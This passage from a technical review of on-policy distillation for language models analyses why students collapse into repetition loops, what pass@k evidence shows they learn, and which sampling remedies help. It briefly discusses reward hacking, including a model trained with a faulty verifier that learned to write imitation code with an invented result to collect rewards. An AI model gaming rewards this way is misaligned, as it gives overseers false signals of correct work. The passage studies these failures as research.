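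This explanation does not rule out reward hacking, since a student that never stops would be exploiting a score that wrongly penalises sensible endings. But the fault would lie in how the software compares the two models, and a few lines of code could correct it. The claim that teachers misjudge unfamiliar text would need other evidence, such as the late collapse that Yang and colleagues observed even after merging the end tokens.

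### Mismatched reasoning patterns

Li and colleagues, who first reported the collapsing pair, attribute such failures to a mismatch in how the two models reason. They use the overlap ratio to measure the models' compatibility. This is the average share of one model's $k$ most likely next tokens that are also among the other model's $k$ most likely. The ratio rose from 72% to 91% in their successful runs but stagnated in failing runs.

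Their main test used Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and two teachers with broadly similar accuracy. The first was Qwen3-4B, answering without extended reasoning, and the second was Qwen3-4B-Base after reinforcement learning, which they expected to reason more like the student. The second teacher had a higher initial overlap with the student and produced a more accurate student. The overlap for the two teachers converged later in training, but the difference in accuracy between the students remained.

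The comparison supports the idea that a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. It doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning style, because the teachers also differ in post-training. A teacher made from a base model by reinforcement learning may well keep the base model's end token, whereas Qwen3-4B uses a different one. Either difference could have favoured the second teacher.

Li and colleagues report that rewards from failing teachers still correlated with the correctness of whole answers. They think the scores contain useful information overall, but the reward may be nearly flat around the student's current behaviour and so give the student no direction in which to improve. That would be a failure of optimisation, the opposite of what Cui and colleagues conclude. Both could be right about different pairs, since scores can track correctness over most answers and still be too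 high for a small group of loops.

### Biased gradients and vanishing signals

Another explanation blames approximations in the loss. Cui and colleagues cite *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) among the works that find bias in approximate reverse-KL updates. Top-k distillation shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose the software adds up the reverse-KL terms only for tokens on a list $S$, without rescaling the probabilities. The gradient is

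$$\sum_{v \in S} \nabla \pi(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)} + 1\right].$$

The "+1" has no effect over the full vocabulary, because the probabilities always sum to one and their gradients cancel. With only a partial list of tokens, the "+1" adds the gradient of the list's total probability, so training pushes probability towards tokens outside the list even when the student matches the teacher exactly. Rescaling the list's probabilities to sum to one removes this push.

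This bias cannot explain the collapse that Cui and colleagues studied, because they used sampled-token distillation, which has no list of top tokens. Zhang and colleagues saw the same failure with and without such a list. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the top 16 tokens, the share of rollouts reaching the length limit rose from 14% to 100%. Zhao and colleagues found that top-16 and full-vocabulary training behaved alike in a different teacher-student pair, which stalled without collapsing. A biased gradient may still worsen other runs, especially if the list is short or misses much of the probability.

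Zhao and colleagues themselves propose that the learning signal fades too early. They compared teachers made by training the student further with reinforcement learning to teachers that had more parameters than the student. After 200 updates, the loss had fallen by 96.2% on average with the reinforcement-trained teachers and by 25.1% with the larger ones. Students recovered 71% to 77% of the accuracy gap with the reinforcement-trained teachers and 13% to 48% with the larger ones.

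The signal estimate is the squared size of the gradient divided by twice the remaining loss. With larger teachers, this ratio fell about tenfold while more than 60% of the loss remained, and training made little progress afterwards. The estimate includes sampling noise, and the experiment doesn't show why the gradient weakened.

A fading signal can explain why a student stops improving, but not why it learns to write until the length limit. The students in these runs ended more accurate than they started, and the reported failure was that they plateaued. In the collapsed run, training drastically changed the student's behaviour. This is a different failure of on-policy distillation, because the student learned the wrong thing rather than too little.

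### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most of the evidence comes from runs that differ in several ways at once. Changing one factor at a time, with the same student, prompts and length limit, would give clearer answers.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's scores favour bad text | Merge the end tokens, then repeat the ranking and the training | Loops still rank highest and still spread |
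| The models use different end tokens | Merge the end tokens and change nothing else | Loops and truncation stay rare |
| The models reason differently | Compare equally accurate teachers that share the student's end token but differ in overlap | Only the low-overlap teacher causes a collapse |
| The top-k gradient is biased | Compare top-k and full-vocabulary losses from the same checkpoint | Only the top-k run collapses |
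| The learning signal vanishes | Track the gradient and the text at every step | The gradient fades first, and restoring it prevents the decline |

Recording reverse KL per token and summed over whole answers would show which quantity training improves. In the collapsed run, average length rose from 1,180 to 8,160 tokens, so the summed KL increased unless the per-token average fell by a factor of about seven. If the sum increased, the student moved further from its teacher over whole answers even as its token-level scores improved.

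Researchers could also vary how thoroughly they optimise, using more rollouts per prompt, larger students or sampling that tries the teacher's preferred tokens. Better optimisation should make the collapse faster or more complete if the teacher's scores reward bad text, but rarer if the student is stuck short of a good optimum.

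## If the scores are so noisy, why does the method often work?

On-policy distillation has made many students better at mathematics, although the sign of the teacher's reward on a final answer can be wrong a third to half of the time. Ding and Zhang found that students improved about as fast when trained on rollouts with misleading final-answer rewards as on other rollouts. This shows less tolerance of noise than it seems to, because the final answer is only a handful of tokens in a long rollout, and the students still trained on the rewards for all the other tokens.

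### Which tokens carry the learning?

Most token rewards, right or wrong, barely affect the student, because it is already nearly certain of most tokens and training hardly changes their probabilities. Repeated tokens in a loop are one example. Ding and Zhang confirmed this by training only on the tokens the student had rated most probable. Accuracy did not noticeably improve, and replacing the teacher's rewards on these tokens with random numbers between −1 and 1 made no difference. Training on only the 20% of tokens with the lowest student probabilities worked about as well as training on all of them.

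Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and gave every token in that lowest 20% the same reward, −0.5. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME24 rose about as much as it had with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the teacher. With a fixed reward of +0.2 instead, its answers shrank to almost nothing within 40 steps and turned into garbled text. Ding and Zhang conclude that the gains may come less from the teacher's knowledge than from suppressing unlikely tokens that the student samples.

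A fixed reward on every token would teach the student nothing on average, because the updates at each prefix cancel out. The information comes from applying the reward only to unlikely tokens. Suppose the student gives a sensible token probability 0.9 and an odd one 0.1, and only the odd one is penalised, by −0.5. The average update lowers the odd token's logit by 0.045 and raises the sensible token's by the same amount. With a reward of +0.2 instead, the signs reverse, and the next rollouts contain more odd tokens. A real teacher can have much the same effect as the fixed penalty just by rating the student's strangest tokens as strange, which is much easier than judging whether a solution is correct.

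The student in this experiment had a lot of unused ability. Ding and Zhang trained and tested it with its thinking mode off, so it answered without a separate reasoning phase. Its average score on three competition benchmarks was 9.6% before training, 22.2% after distillation and 35.8% after a refined version of the teacher-free method. The untrained model scores 35.2% with thinking mode on. The refined method lengthened the student's answers, and most of its gain disappeared when training skipped the positions where words such as "wait" were likely choices. The experiment is good evidence that this student could recover long-form reasoning without a teacher, but it provides little evidence about students that lack that ability.

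### Does the student learn to solve new problems?

One way to find out is to give the untrained student more attempts. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. If the student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose training raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.2. Pass@1 rises tenfold, but pass@256 only goes from 0.994 to nearly 1. A gain that shrinks as $k$ grows therefore suggests that the student has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

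Cui and colleagues found this pattern with two teachers, JustRL-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, both made by applying reinforcement learning to the model used as the student. They sampled 256 answers to each of 90 AIME problems. The trained students were well ahead of the untrained student at $k = 1$, but it caught up as $k$ increased. Among the problems the untrained student could solve at all, training raised the success rate on 90.6% with JustRL and 84.4% with DeepScaleR.

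They also looked for problems that the student could solve only after training. Whenever a trained student had solved a problem that the untrained one had not, they drew 768 more answers from the untrained student and checked the reasoning by hand, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. After this audit, the untrained student had solved 73 problems and the trained students 65 and 63, and neither trained student had solved a problem that the untrained one had not.

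The audit was one-sided, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. The trained students got no extra attempts, and the manual review could only add problems to the untrained student's total or remove them from the trained students' totals. The difference between 73 and 65 therefore doesn't measure lost ability. The important finding is that no counterexample remained after the audit. This result comes from teachers that were derived from the student and so had little unfamiliar to offer it.

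*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) provides similar evidence with a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, and three smaller Qwen3 students. Problems that the untrained student never solved in 32 or 48 attempts supplied at most an eighth of the gain from training. In all 27 comparisons, the trained student's accuracy on a single attempt also stayed below the share of problems that the untrained student had solved at least once, though this is weaker evidence because it compares one attempt with the best of dozens. The one large exception was on hard problems, where the 4-billion-parameter student went from solving 12 AIME 2026 problems at least once (40%) to solving 21 (70%).

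The effect of distillation also depends on the subject. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, compared eight teacher-student pairs on mathematics, programming and factual questions. In mathematics, distillation raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024 in 10 of 16 combinations of teacher and benchmark. Averaged over four benchmarks, the JustRL pair lost 2.5 points at 1,024 attempts. They found no such reversals in programming or factual questions, where distillation's advantage often grew with more attempts. On MBPP+, a set of Python tasks, one student's gain grew from 2.3 points at one attempt to 18.8 at 512.

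Pass@1 can rise while pass@1024 falls because the two measures are sensitive to changes on different problems. For example, on a test of two problems, training might raise the success rate on the first from 0.3 to 0.6 and lower it on the second from 0.001 to 0.0005. Average pass@1 then rises by about 15 points. With 1,024 attempts, the student is almost certain to solve the first problem both before and after training, but its chance of solving the second falls from 64% to 40%, so average pass@1024 drops by 12 points. Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the teacher is more accurate than the student on every problem.

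### A skill that came from the teacher

The strongest evidence against pure self-improvement comes from an artificial task in which the experimenters controlled what each model knew. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) made up random lookup tables that assign a digit to each pair of digits. Their students knew 20 of these tables and could apply them in a chain, but could not do branching calculations, which require holding one result while working out another. The teachers were copies of the student with extra training, either on branching calculations or on five more tables.

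Students that learned from the branching teacher solved 79.1% of problems whose structure neither they nor the teacher had seen in training. When the teacher was an unchanged copy of the student, students solved 0.7%. This control rules out extra practice as the cause. It does not test the fixed penalty that Ding and Zhang used, because a teacher identical to the student gives every token a reward of zero.

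These results are easier to reconcile with the pass@k evidence when we look at single tokens instead of whole answers. Suppose a solution needs seven correct decisions, and the student makes each with probability 0.3. It will complete the solution about once in 4,600 attempts, so a test with 256 samples will probably count the problem as unsolvable. But the student often samples each correct choice, and the teacher can reward each one. If training raises the probability of each decision to 0.97, the student succeeds 81% of the time. Training can therefore produce answers that are new in practice from choices the student already made some of the time.

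Facts transferred much less well. After learning from the teacher that knew the five extra tables, students correctly answered only 13.1% of simple questions about them. A student that has never seen a table is unlikely to give the right digit a high probability, and reverse KL scales the update for each token by the student's probability. Switching to forward KL, still on the student's own text, raised accuracy from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma-2-2B.

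Tang and Yang found the same split outside the artificial task. A teacher trained on competition mathematics raised a Qwen3-4B-Base student's score from 17.4% to 23.9% on 201 problems, while a teacher trained on recent facts passed on none of those facts. The facts teacher also raised the student's mathematics score, to 19.4%, although it was worse at mathematics than the student. This four-problem gain may be chance, but it is also consistent with part of the gain needing no knowledge from the teacher.

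### Training on problems the student fails

If students build on what they already do partly right, distillation should be least useful where they do little right. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and, in the main runs, Qwen3-4B as the teacher. They selected 1,034 mathematics problems that the student solved at most 75% of the time, trained on 904 of them and tested mainly on the 30 problems of AIME24. The configurations differed in the direction of the KL divergence, the training software and whether training updated every parameter or only a small module that steers a frozen student.

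All eight configurations counted lost accuracy, even though the KL divergence from the teacher kept falling during training. If training had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, and eight results in the same direction would have a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^8$, or 0.0078. Yet the same software raised the accuracy of a weaker student, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, from 43.6% to 48.2% on the 1,319 grade-school test problems of GSM8K, which is very unlikely to be chance.

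Yang and colleagues suggest that the teacher continues the student's errors instead of correcting them. Suppose a student writes 7 × 8 = 54 partway through a longer calculation. The probabilities below are made up.

| What the student writes | Student | Teacher | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong product, 54 | 0.30 | 0.001 | −5.7 |
| Next, a sum that uses 54 | 0.90 | 0.98 | +0.09 |
| Next, "Wait", to go back and check | 0.05 | 0.01 | −1.6 |

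Distillation can correct the mistake in the first row, where the text so far is correct and the teacher predicts the right product. Once the student has written 54, the teacher predicts how a solution containing 54 would continue. Training then makes the student more likely to carry the error through and less likely to recheck it. If the error is a simple slip, the large penalty in the first row may outweigh these harmful rewards in the later rows. If the student takes a plausible but wrong approach to a hard problem, the teacher may not penalise the mistake when the student makes it, leaving only the harmful rewards.

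The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, because it consists mainly of divergence and accuracy falling together. The accuracy figures are also very noisy. One problem is worth 3.3 points on a 30-problem test, and three runs of the same configuration with different random seeds changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The untrained student's own score varied between 40.0% and 46.7% across tests. On AIME25, which also has 30 problems, the two fully fine-tuned students from the paper's own training software each gained 3.3 points, the equivalent of one problem.

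The sign test is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. The configurations share test problems, so their results are not independent. Two of the eight also did not use on-policy distillation. One used reinforcement learning without a teacher, and the other imitated reference solutions. The five main configurations alone give a p-value of 0.063.

The successful GSM8K run does not isolate the cause either, since it changed the student, the teacher, the problem difficulty, the training length and the use of thinking mode all at once. It also fits poorly with the paper's summary that distillation works when correct text dominates. The GSM8K student got more than half the test problems wrong before training, and presumably a similar share of the training problems. The student in the successful JustRL run started with only 20.9% of its AIME answers correct. A high failure rate therefore doesn't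 prevent learning. The worked example suggests that success depends instead on whether the teacher penalises mistakes at the point where the student makes them. Nobody has yet measured this across easy and hard problems.

Wang and colleagues, cited earlier on length exploitation, also conclude that the quality of the teacher's rewards on the student's text matters more than the teacher's own ability. Early progress is a poor guide to that quality. In their comparison of four teachers, students of the two weakest improved rapidly on MATH500 in the first steps but soon plateaued.

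### What can a student learn from a noisy expert?

A student can in principle become better than a noisy teacher, if the noise has the right form. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume that there is a clean expert $q^*$ but that the student can consult only a corrupted version of it. At every prefix $c$, the corrupted expert chooses token $v$ with probability

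$$q(v \mid c) = (1-\eta)\,q^*(v \mid c) + \eta\,\nu(v \mid c),$$

where $\eta$ is the share of noise and $\nu$ describes which tokens the noise favours. The aim is to match the clean expert.

Sriraman and colleagues prove that when a student learns from answers the noisy expert wrote, the number of examples needed can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with answer length. With 1% noise, only about 0.004% of 1,000-token answers contain no corrupted token, and the text after the first corrupted token may contain nothing about how to solve the problem. If the student instead writes the text and gets the expert's advice at each position, bad advice doesn't change the text that follows. The number of rollouts needed then grows at most with the square of the length, provided $\eta$ and $\nu$ are known.

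In practice nobody knows them. The guarantee for unknown noise assumes that the clean expert always has one right token and that the student is capable of copying it exactly. It also assumes that the noise never gives any single token more than a probability $\rho$, with

$$\eta(1+\rho) < 1.$$

This condition keeps the right token ahead. The noisy expert gives that token a probability of at least $1-\eta$ and any wrong token at most $\eta\rho$, and the first bound is larger exactly when the condition holds. If the noise spreads evenly over 100,000 tokens, the right token stays ahead even when 99.9% of the advice is noise. If the noise always falls on the same wrong token, $\rho$ is 1 and the right token stays ahead as long as the noise is below 50%.

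This guarantee doesn't cover a teacher that continues a repetition loop. In the earlier example, the teacher gives another repetition a probability of 0.99, when the right choice is to leave the loop. The wrong token is far ahead, and more queries would only make the student copy the teacher's error more precisely. The same happens when the teacher gives high probability to text that builds on a wrong step.

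The theory's guarantees apply to new algorithms, so they do not fully justify ordinary on-policy distillation either. In one experiment, small models were trained by an expert to add 31 numbers modulo 7. The expert had a 20% chance of corruption at each token, and its advice became pure noise after the first error in the text, which comes closer to the problem of unfamiliar prefixes. Ordinary on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million queries. A variant in which the student always writes its most likely token, and so strays less often, reached perfect accuracy. The noise was still uniform, however, so it favoured no particular mistake.

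### Errors that cancel and errors that build up

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random verifier errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors by producing that property, but it has no way to make random errors more frequent.

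Random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction, as long as they are not too frequent. If the verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate $f_+$ and rejects correct ones at a rate $f_-$, the signal shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - f_+ - f_-.$$

With both error rates at 20%, $J$ is 0.6, and training is slower but still moves in the right direction. If we treat the sign of the final-answer reward as a verdict, the smallest teacher that Ding and Zhang tested has a $J$ of about 0.39, so random errors at that teacher's rates would still leave a usable signal.

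A fixed teacher always gives the same text the same score, so its errors aren't literally random. Their effects on the student's shared parameters can still largely cancel, but only if the errors vary from prefix to prefix without a common pattern. Errors on loops do have a common pattern, and if the teacher scores repetition too highly at thousands of similar prefixes, averaging over more rollouts makes the bias clearer instead of removing it.

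*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of error by training models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty verifier. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format also only delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid the format. Accepting every answer that contained a chosen word did lasting damage, and the amount depended on the word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still reasoned mostly correctly, but its accuracy levelled off below its potential. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

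The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Narrowing the range to answers on one side of the correct value lowered the initial error rate but made the final result worse, apparently because the model learned to err in that direction. For the chosen words and phrases, the outcome depended on how often the model used them at the start and whether the accompanying behaviour helped or hurt. Rare and harmful patterns tended to disappear because the verifier still rewarded correct answers, which seldom contained them.

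On-policy distillation has no such counterweight because the basic method doesn't check the answer, so a rare loop can spread as described earlier. The comparison is imperfect because these verifiers scored whole answers rather than single tokens. A teacher may do little harm even if it misjudges half of all final answers, as long as those mistakes have nothing in common, but it can ruin a training run by misjudging only repetition.

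## Can training text be sampled so that the teacher recognises it?

A teacher that misjudges repetition does little harm if the student never trains on repetitive text. Several remedies therefore change which prefixes appear in training and leave the teacher's probabilities as they are. Some let the teacher write part of the text. Others narrow the student's choices, add good answers from elsewhere or start with a better student.

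### Mixing the two models at every token

MiniLLM draws each training token from a weighted average of the two models' probabilities:

$$\tilde p(y_t \mid c_t) = \alpha\, q(y_t \mid c_t) + (1-\alpha)\, \pi(y_t \mid c_t).$$

Gu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 in their main experiments, so each token has a 20% chance of coming from the teacher and otherwise comes from the student. Both models continue from the same text.

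The mixture only slightly reduces how often a single unlikely token is sampled, but it makes long runs of them much rarer. Because it gives the teacher a weight of 0.2, it lowers a token's probability by at most a fifth. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the mixture samples it with probability 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.482. These reductions multiply, so a run of 20 such tokens becomes (0.6/0.482)²⁰, or about 80, times rarer.

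Mixing also creates a statistical problem, because the objective is an average over text that the student would write alone. Importance weights correct for this by counting each sample according to how much more or less likely it would have been under the student. At position $t$ the exact weight is

$$w_t = \prod_{t'=1}^{t} \frac{\pi(y_{t'} \mid c_{t'})}{\tilde p(y_{t'} \mid c_{t'})}.$$

Each factor can be as high as 1.25, so over 500 tokens the product can reach about 10⁴⁸, and a handful of answers could dominate an update. Gu and colleagues therefore keep only the last factor:

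$$w_t \approx \frac{\pi(y_t \mid c_t)}{\tilde p(y_t \mid c_t)}.$$

This approximation is meant to reduce noise, but it also limits how much the student learns from text that mixing makes rarer. In the example, the exact weight at the end of the 20-token run is about 80, which cancels the 80-fold drop in frequency. Averaged over enough samples, the student would learn as much from the run as it would without mixing. The one-step weight is only 1.24, so the run has much less effect on training than it would without mixing. The bias that the approximation introduces is probably part of why mixing works.

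Removing teacher-mixed sampling lowered the best validation Rouge-L score from 27.4 to 22.3 for the 125-million-parameter student, with MiniLLM's other safeguards still in place. Gu and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for students of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters. A value of 0.2 generally worked well, and the larger students were less sensitive to $\alpha$. Sampling this way takes more computation, because the teacher has to run at every step of generation instead of scoring a finished answer in one pass.

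### Letting the teacher replace unlikely tokens

In *Speculative Knowledge Distillation*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed a more selective form of mixing, in which the teacher intervenes only when the student writes something the teacher would rank low.

1. The student proposes the next five tokens.
2. The teacher scores all five in one pass and checks whether each is among its 25 most likely tokens at that position.
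3. The software keeps the tokens before the first one that fails. It discards that token and everything after it, and samples a replacement from the teacher.
4. The student continues from there until the answer is complete.

The student then learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position of the resulting text. The procedure borrows from speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small one draft text for it to check. The usual acceptance rule in speculative decoding reproduces the large model's distribution exactly, so using it in distillation would amount to training on the teacher's own text. The top-25 rule is looser and can accept a token to which the teacher gives a probability of one in a thousand, if that token is among the teacher's 25 most likely.

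The teacher replaces fewer of the student's tokens as training proceeds, without any set schedule. In a translation task with Gemma-2B-IT, a student that had general instruction training but no training on the task, the teacher at first replaced 40.9% of the tokens. The share fell to 9.7% within 150 steps and to 5.4% after 1,225. Training therefore starts close to imitation of the teacher and ends close to ordinary on-policy distillation. Tightening the cut-off during training did not improve on a constant 25, and cut-offs from 5 to 50 all did better than either imitation or on-policy distillation alone.

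The table compares four sources of training text for this student. Its teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on each task. The tasks were translation from Assamese to English (scored with COMET, a learned quality measure), dialogue summarisation (scored with Rouge-L) and GSM8K arithmetic problems (scored by accuracy), each with about 1,000 training prompts. In the last three columns, the student was first fine-tuned on reference answers.

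| Training text | Translation | Summaries | GSM8K | Translation, fine-tuned start | Summaries, fine-tuned start | GSM8K, fine-tuned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 73.3 | 34.1 | 22.5 | 73.5 | 34.4 | 22.0 |
| Half reference, half student | 74.8 | 34.9 | 26.2 | 74.6 | 34.4 | 26.2 |
| Student's own answers | 36.1 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 74.6 | 34.8 | 28.8 |
| Speculative sampling | 75.3 | 35.0 | 29.1 | 75.0 | 35.4 | 29.2 |

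From the first starting point, on-policy distillation lowered the student's translation score below the 44.5 it had before training, while speculative sampling raised it to 75.3. After fine-tuning, the difference between the two methods almost disappeared. On GSM8K it shrank from 3.8 points to 0.4, or about five of the 1,319 test questions. A smaller Qwen2 student kept somewhat more of the advantage after fine-tuning, scoring 33.4% on GSM8K with speculative sampling and 32.2% with on-policy distillation. The teacher's interventions thus help most when the student's own text is poor.

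They also take less computation than having the teacher write everything. Xu and colleagues estimate that sampling takes 1.72 times as much computation as in on-policy distillation if the teacher rejects a tenth of the student's tokens, and 3.5 times as much if the teacher writes all the text.

The top-25 rule filters out strange text more reliably than wrong text. One early training sample was about an igloo with five rows of 12 snow bricks and five rows of 8. Even with the teacher's replacements, the sampled solution multiplied both 12 and 8 by ten and got 200 bricks instead of 100. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, all ten digits can fit inside the teacher's top 25, so an arithmetic error can pass the check even when the teacher gives it a very low probability.

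### A loop already under way

Teacher-mixed sampling and speculative sampling both depend on the teacher assigning low probability to bad text. Inside a repetition loop, however, the teacher assigns high probability to the next repeat because it also tends to copy. In the earlier worked example, the student repeats with probability 0.90 and the teacher with probability 0.99, so drawing a share $\alpha = 0.2$ of tokens from the teacher raises the repeat probability to 0.918. The average stay in the loop rises from 10 tokens to 12, and the chance of staying for another 100 tokens becomes about seven times as high.

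Top-25 acceptance always accepts the repeated token, since it is the teacher's first choice. It can also keep the student in the loop longer. Suppose half of the tokens that would take the student out of the loop fall outside the teacher's top 25. The software replaces each one with a sample from the teacher, which is almost certainly the repeated token. The student's chance of leaving at each step then falls from 0.10 to about 0.05, and the average stay doubles to 20 tokens.

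Mixing would help the student escape a loop if the student were more confident than the teacher in repeating. If the student repeats with probability 0.99 and the teacher with probability 0.90, the mixture leaves the loop at 2.8% of steps, compared with 1% for the student alone. But the measurements inside loops described earlier suggest that the teacher is usually at least as confident as the student.

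Both methods are better at keeping loops from starting. A good teacher may still give the first copy of a sentence a low probability, so the mixture samples it less often, and the top-25 rule may replace one of its tokens. This protection is weaker than the factor of 80 suggests, because the teacher's probabilities rise as the copying continues. If the teacher gives only the first five copied tokens a probability of 0.01 and then matches the student's probabilities, the loop becomes about three times rarer instead of 80 times.

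In one sample from *Speculative Knowledge Distillation*, the teacher's replacements kept the student out of a loop. Asked to translate a sentence about a long war, the Qwen2 student alone wrote "in the past" over and over. With the replacements, it wrote a fluent sentence but got many of the details wrong. The figures for loops above are calculated from the sampling rules and made-up probabilities. Neither set of experiments started generation inside a loop to measure how often each method gets out.

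### Mixing whole answers

GKD, the method of Agarwal and colleagues, mixes at the level of answers instead of tokens. A fraction $\lambda$ of the training answers comes from the student, and the rest comes from a fixed dataset:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\left[\bar D(y)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\bar D(y)\right],$$

where $\bar D(y)$ is the average divergence between the two models over the positions of answer $y$. The first three rows of the table above correspond to $\lambda$ of 0, 0.5 and 1.

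The half-and-half mixture avoided the collapse in translation when the student started from the poor starting point, and it did best of the three on every task. When the student started from the fine-tuned version, pure student text matched the mixture in translation and beat it on GSM8K by 2.6 points. A fixed share of reference answers thus helped a student that wrote badly, but lowered the GSM8K score of one that already wrote reasonably well. The smaller Qwen2 student was an exception, because without fine-tuning it did slightly worse with the mixture than with pure reference answers on all three tasks.

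The fraction does not make the student's own answers easier for the teacher to judge. Loops in the student's half are as long and as frequent as before, and the reference answers only dilute them. The amount of dilution depends on how the software averages the loss. If it averages over all tokens, and the batch holds four reference answers of 1,000 tokens and four loops of 8,000, the loops still make up 89% of the tokens in the loss. Averaging within each answer first, as in the formula, limits the loops to half of the loss's total weight.

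### Cutting off the student's least likely tokens

Top-p sampling is a way to avoid strange prefixes that takes less compute and doesn't involve the teacher. The software ranks the student's possible next tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches $p$, and samples only from that set. Fu and colleagues use $p = 0.9$ for training rollouts. They argue that unrestricted sampling occasionally picks a very unlikely token, and that the text after it is a poor basis for the teacher's scores. Even if only 1% of the student's probability at each position lies on poor choices, an answer of 10,000 tokens will contain about 100 of them.

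Fu and colleagues measured the effect on AIME24 by averaging accuracy over 32 answers per problem. The student scored 10.0% before training.

| Loss | Unrestricted rollouts | Top-p rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| Teacher's 32 most likely tokens | 17.7% | 23.6% |

The restriction barely improved results with the sampled-token loss, but it helped the top-k loss go from worse than the sampled-token loss to better. A likely reason is that the sampled-token loss directly penalises an odd token when the student draws it, while the top-k loss doesn't directly penalise odd tokens outside the teacher's list, so they keep appearing. The test had only 30 problems, so the gain of 1.2 points may be noise.

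Top-p sampling can make loops much longer. If the threshold is 0.9 and the student gives the repeated token a probability of 0.95, no other token can be sampled. A loop that would last 20 tokens on average without the cutoff then runs to the length limit. This effect did not dominate in Fu and colleagues' experiments, where the top-k loss with top-p rollouts gave shorter answers than the sampled-token baseline. It matters more for a student that already loops.

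Xu and colleagues restricted their students much more tightly, with $p = 0.5$ and a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens even more likely. They used these settings for both the on-policy baseline and speculative sampling. Any token with more than half of the sharpened probability is then always sampled, so the on-policy student could have got stuck in phrases such as "in the past". The sampling settings may therefore explain part of the large gap in their first translation comparison.

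### Reference solutions and a reference model

Stable-OPD, the remedy that Luo and colleagues developed for the sudden collapses described earlier, adds two terms to the distillation loss:

$$L = L_{\text{OPD}} + \lambda_{\text{gold}}\, L_{\text{SFT}} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)\right].$$

The first addition simply trains the student to imitate reference solutions. For every four rollouts the student writes for a problem, the batch contains one complete, correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The teacher does not score these solutions. They guarantee that some text in every batch reaches an answer and stops, even if all the rollouts loop. The second addition penalises the student for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as its starting checkpoint.

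The penalty is unusual among these remedies because it can make a loop easier to leave. If we treat one prefix in isolation, the student that minimises the reverse KL to the teacher plus $\beta$ times the penalty has probabilities

$$\pi^*(v \mid c) \propto q(v \mid c)^{1/(1+\beta)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid c)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

In the loop where the teacher repeats with probability 0.99 and the original student with 0.90, the trained student leaves at 1% of steps without the penalty and at 3.2% with $\beta = 1$. The penalty therefore shortens the average stay from 100 tokens to 31. The collapsed run that Cui and colleagues studied included the same kind of penalty, but its weight of 0.001 would leave the 1% rate of leaving practically unchanged in this example.

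Stable-OPD raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter student on six mathematics benchmarks by 7.2 points, from 28.9% to 36.1%. A 7-billion-parameter student gained 3.8 points, from 43.8% to 47.6%. With a different teacher, the smaller student scored 28.0% under plain distillation, 29.7% with the penalty, and 35.7% with both the penalty and the reference solutions. Most of this improvement came when the reference solutions were added, but no run used them without the penalty.

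Part of the gain may come from the extra good solutions used in training rather than from greater stability. The plain runs used 33,000 solutions for fine-tuning, and Stable-OPD had access to another 13,000 during distillation. Fine-tuning the smaller student on all 46,000 without distillation gave 31.9%, which is better than plain distillation but 4.2 points below Stable-OPD, so the extra data alone don't explain the result. Truncation and repetition also stayed low throughout training with one teacher. With the other, they began to rise towards the end, so Stable-OPD may only have delayed the problem in that pair.

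### Correcting the student's trajectory

Software can also repair a student's answer and train the student on the repaired version. Cui and colleagues call this approach prefix correction and list *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) as an example. It is appealing because a correction can keep most of the student's text, whereas a reference solution replaces it.

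The timing of corrections would matter a great deal. In the completion test described earlier, Qwen3-4B lost nearly half its accuracy when it had to continue from the first quarter of a student's answer. A correction near the end would come too late to prevent most of that loss, unless it also rewrote the earlier steps.

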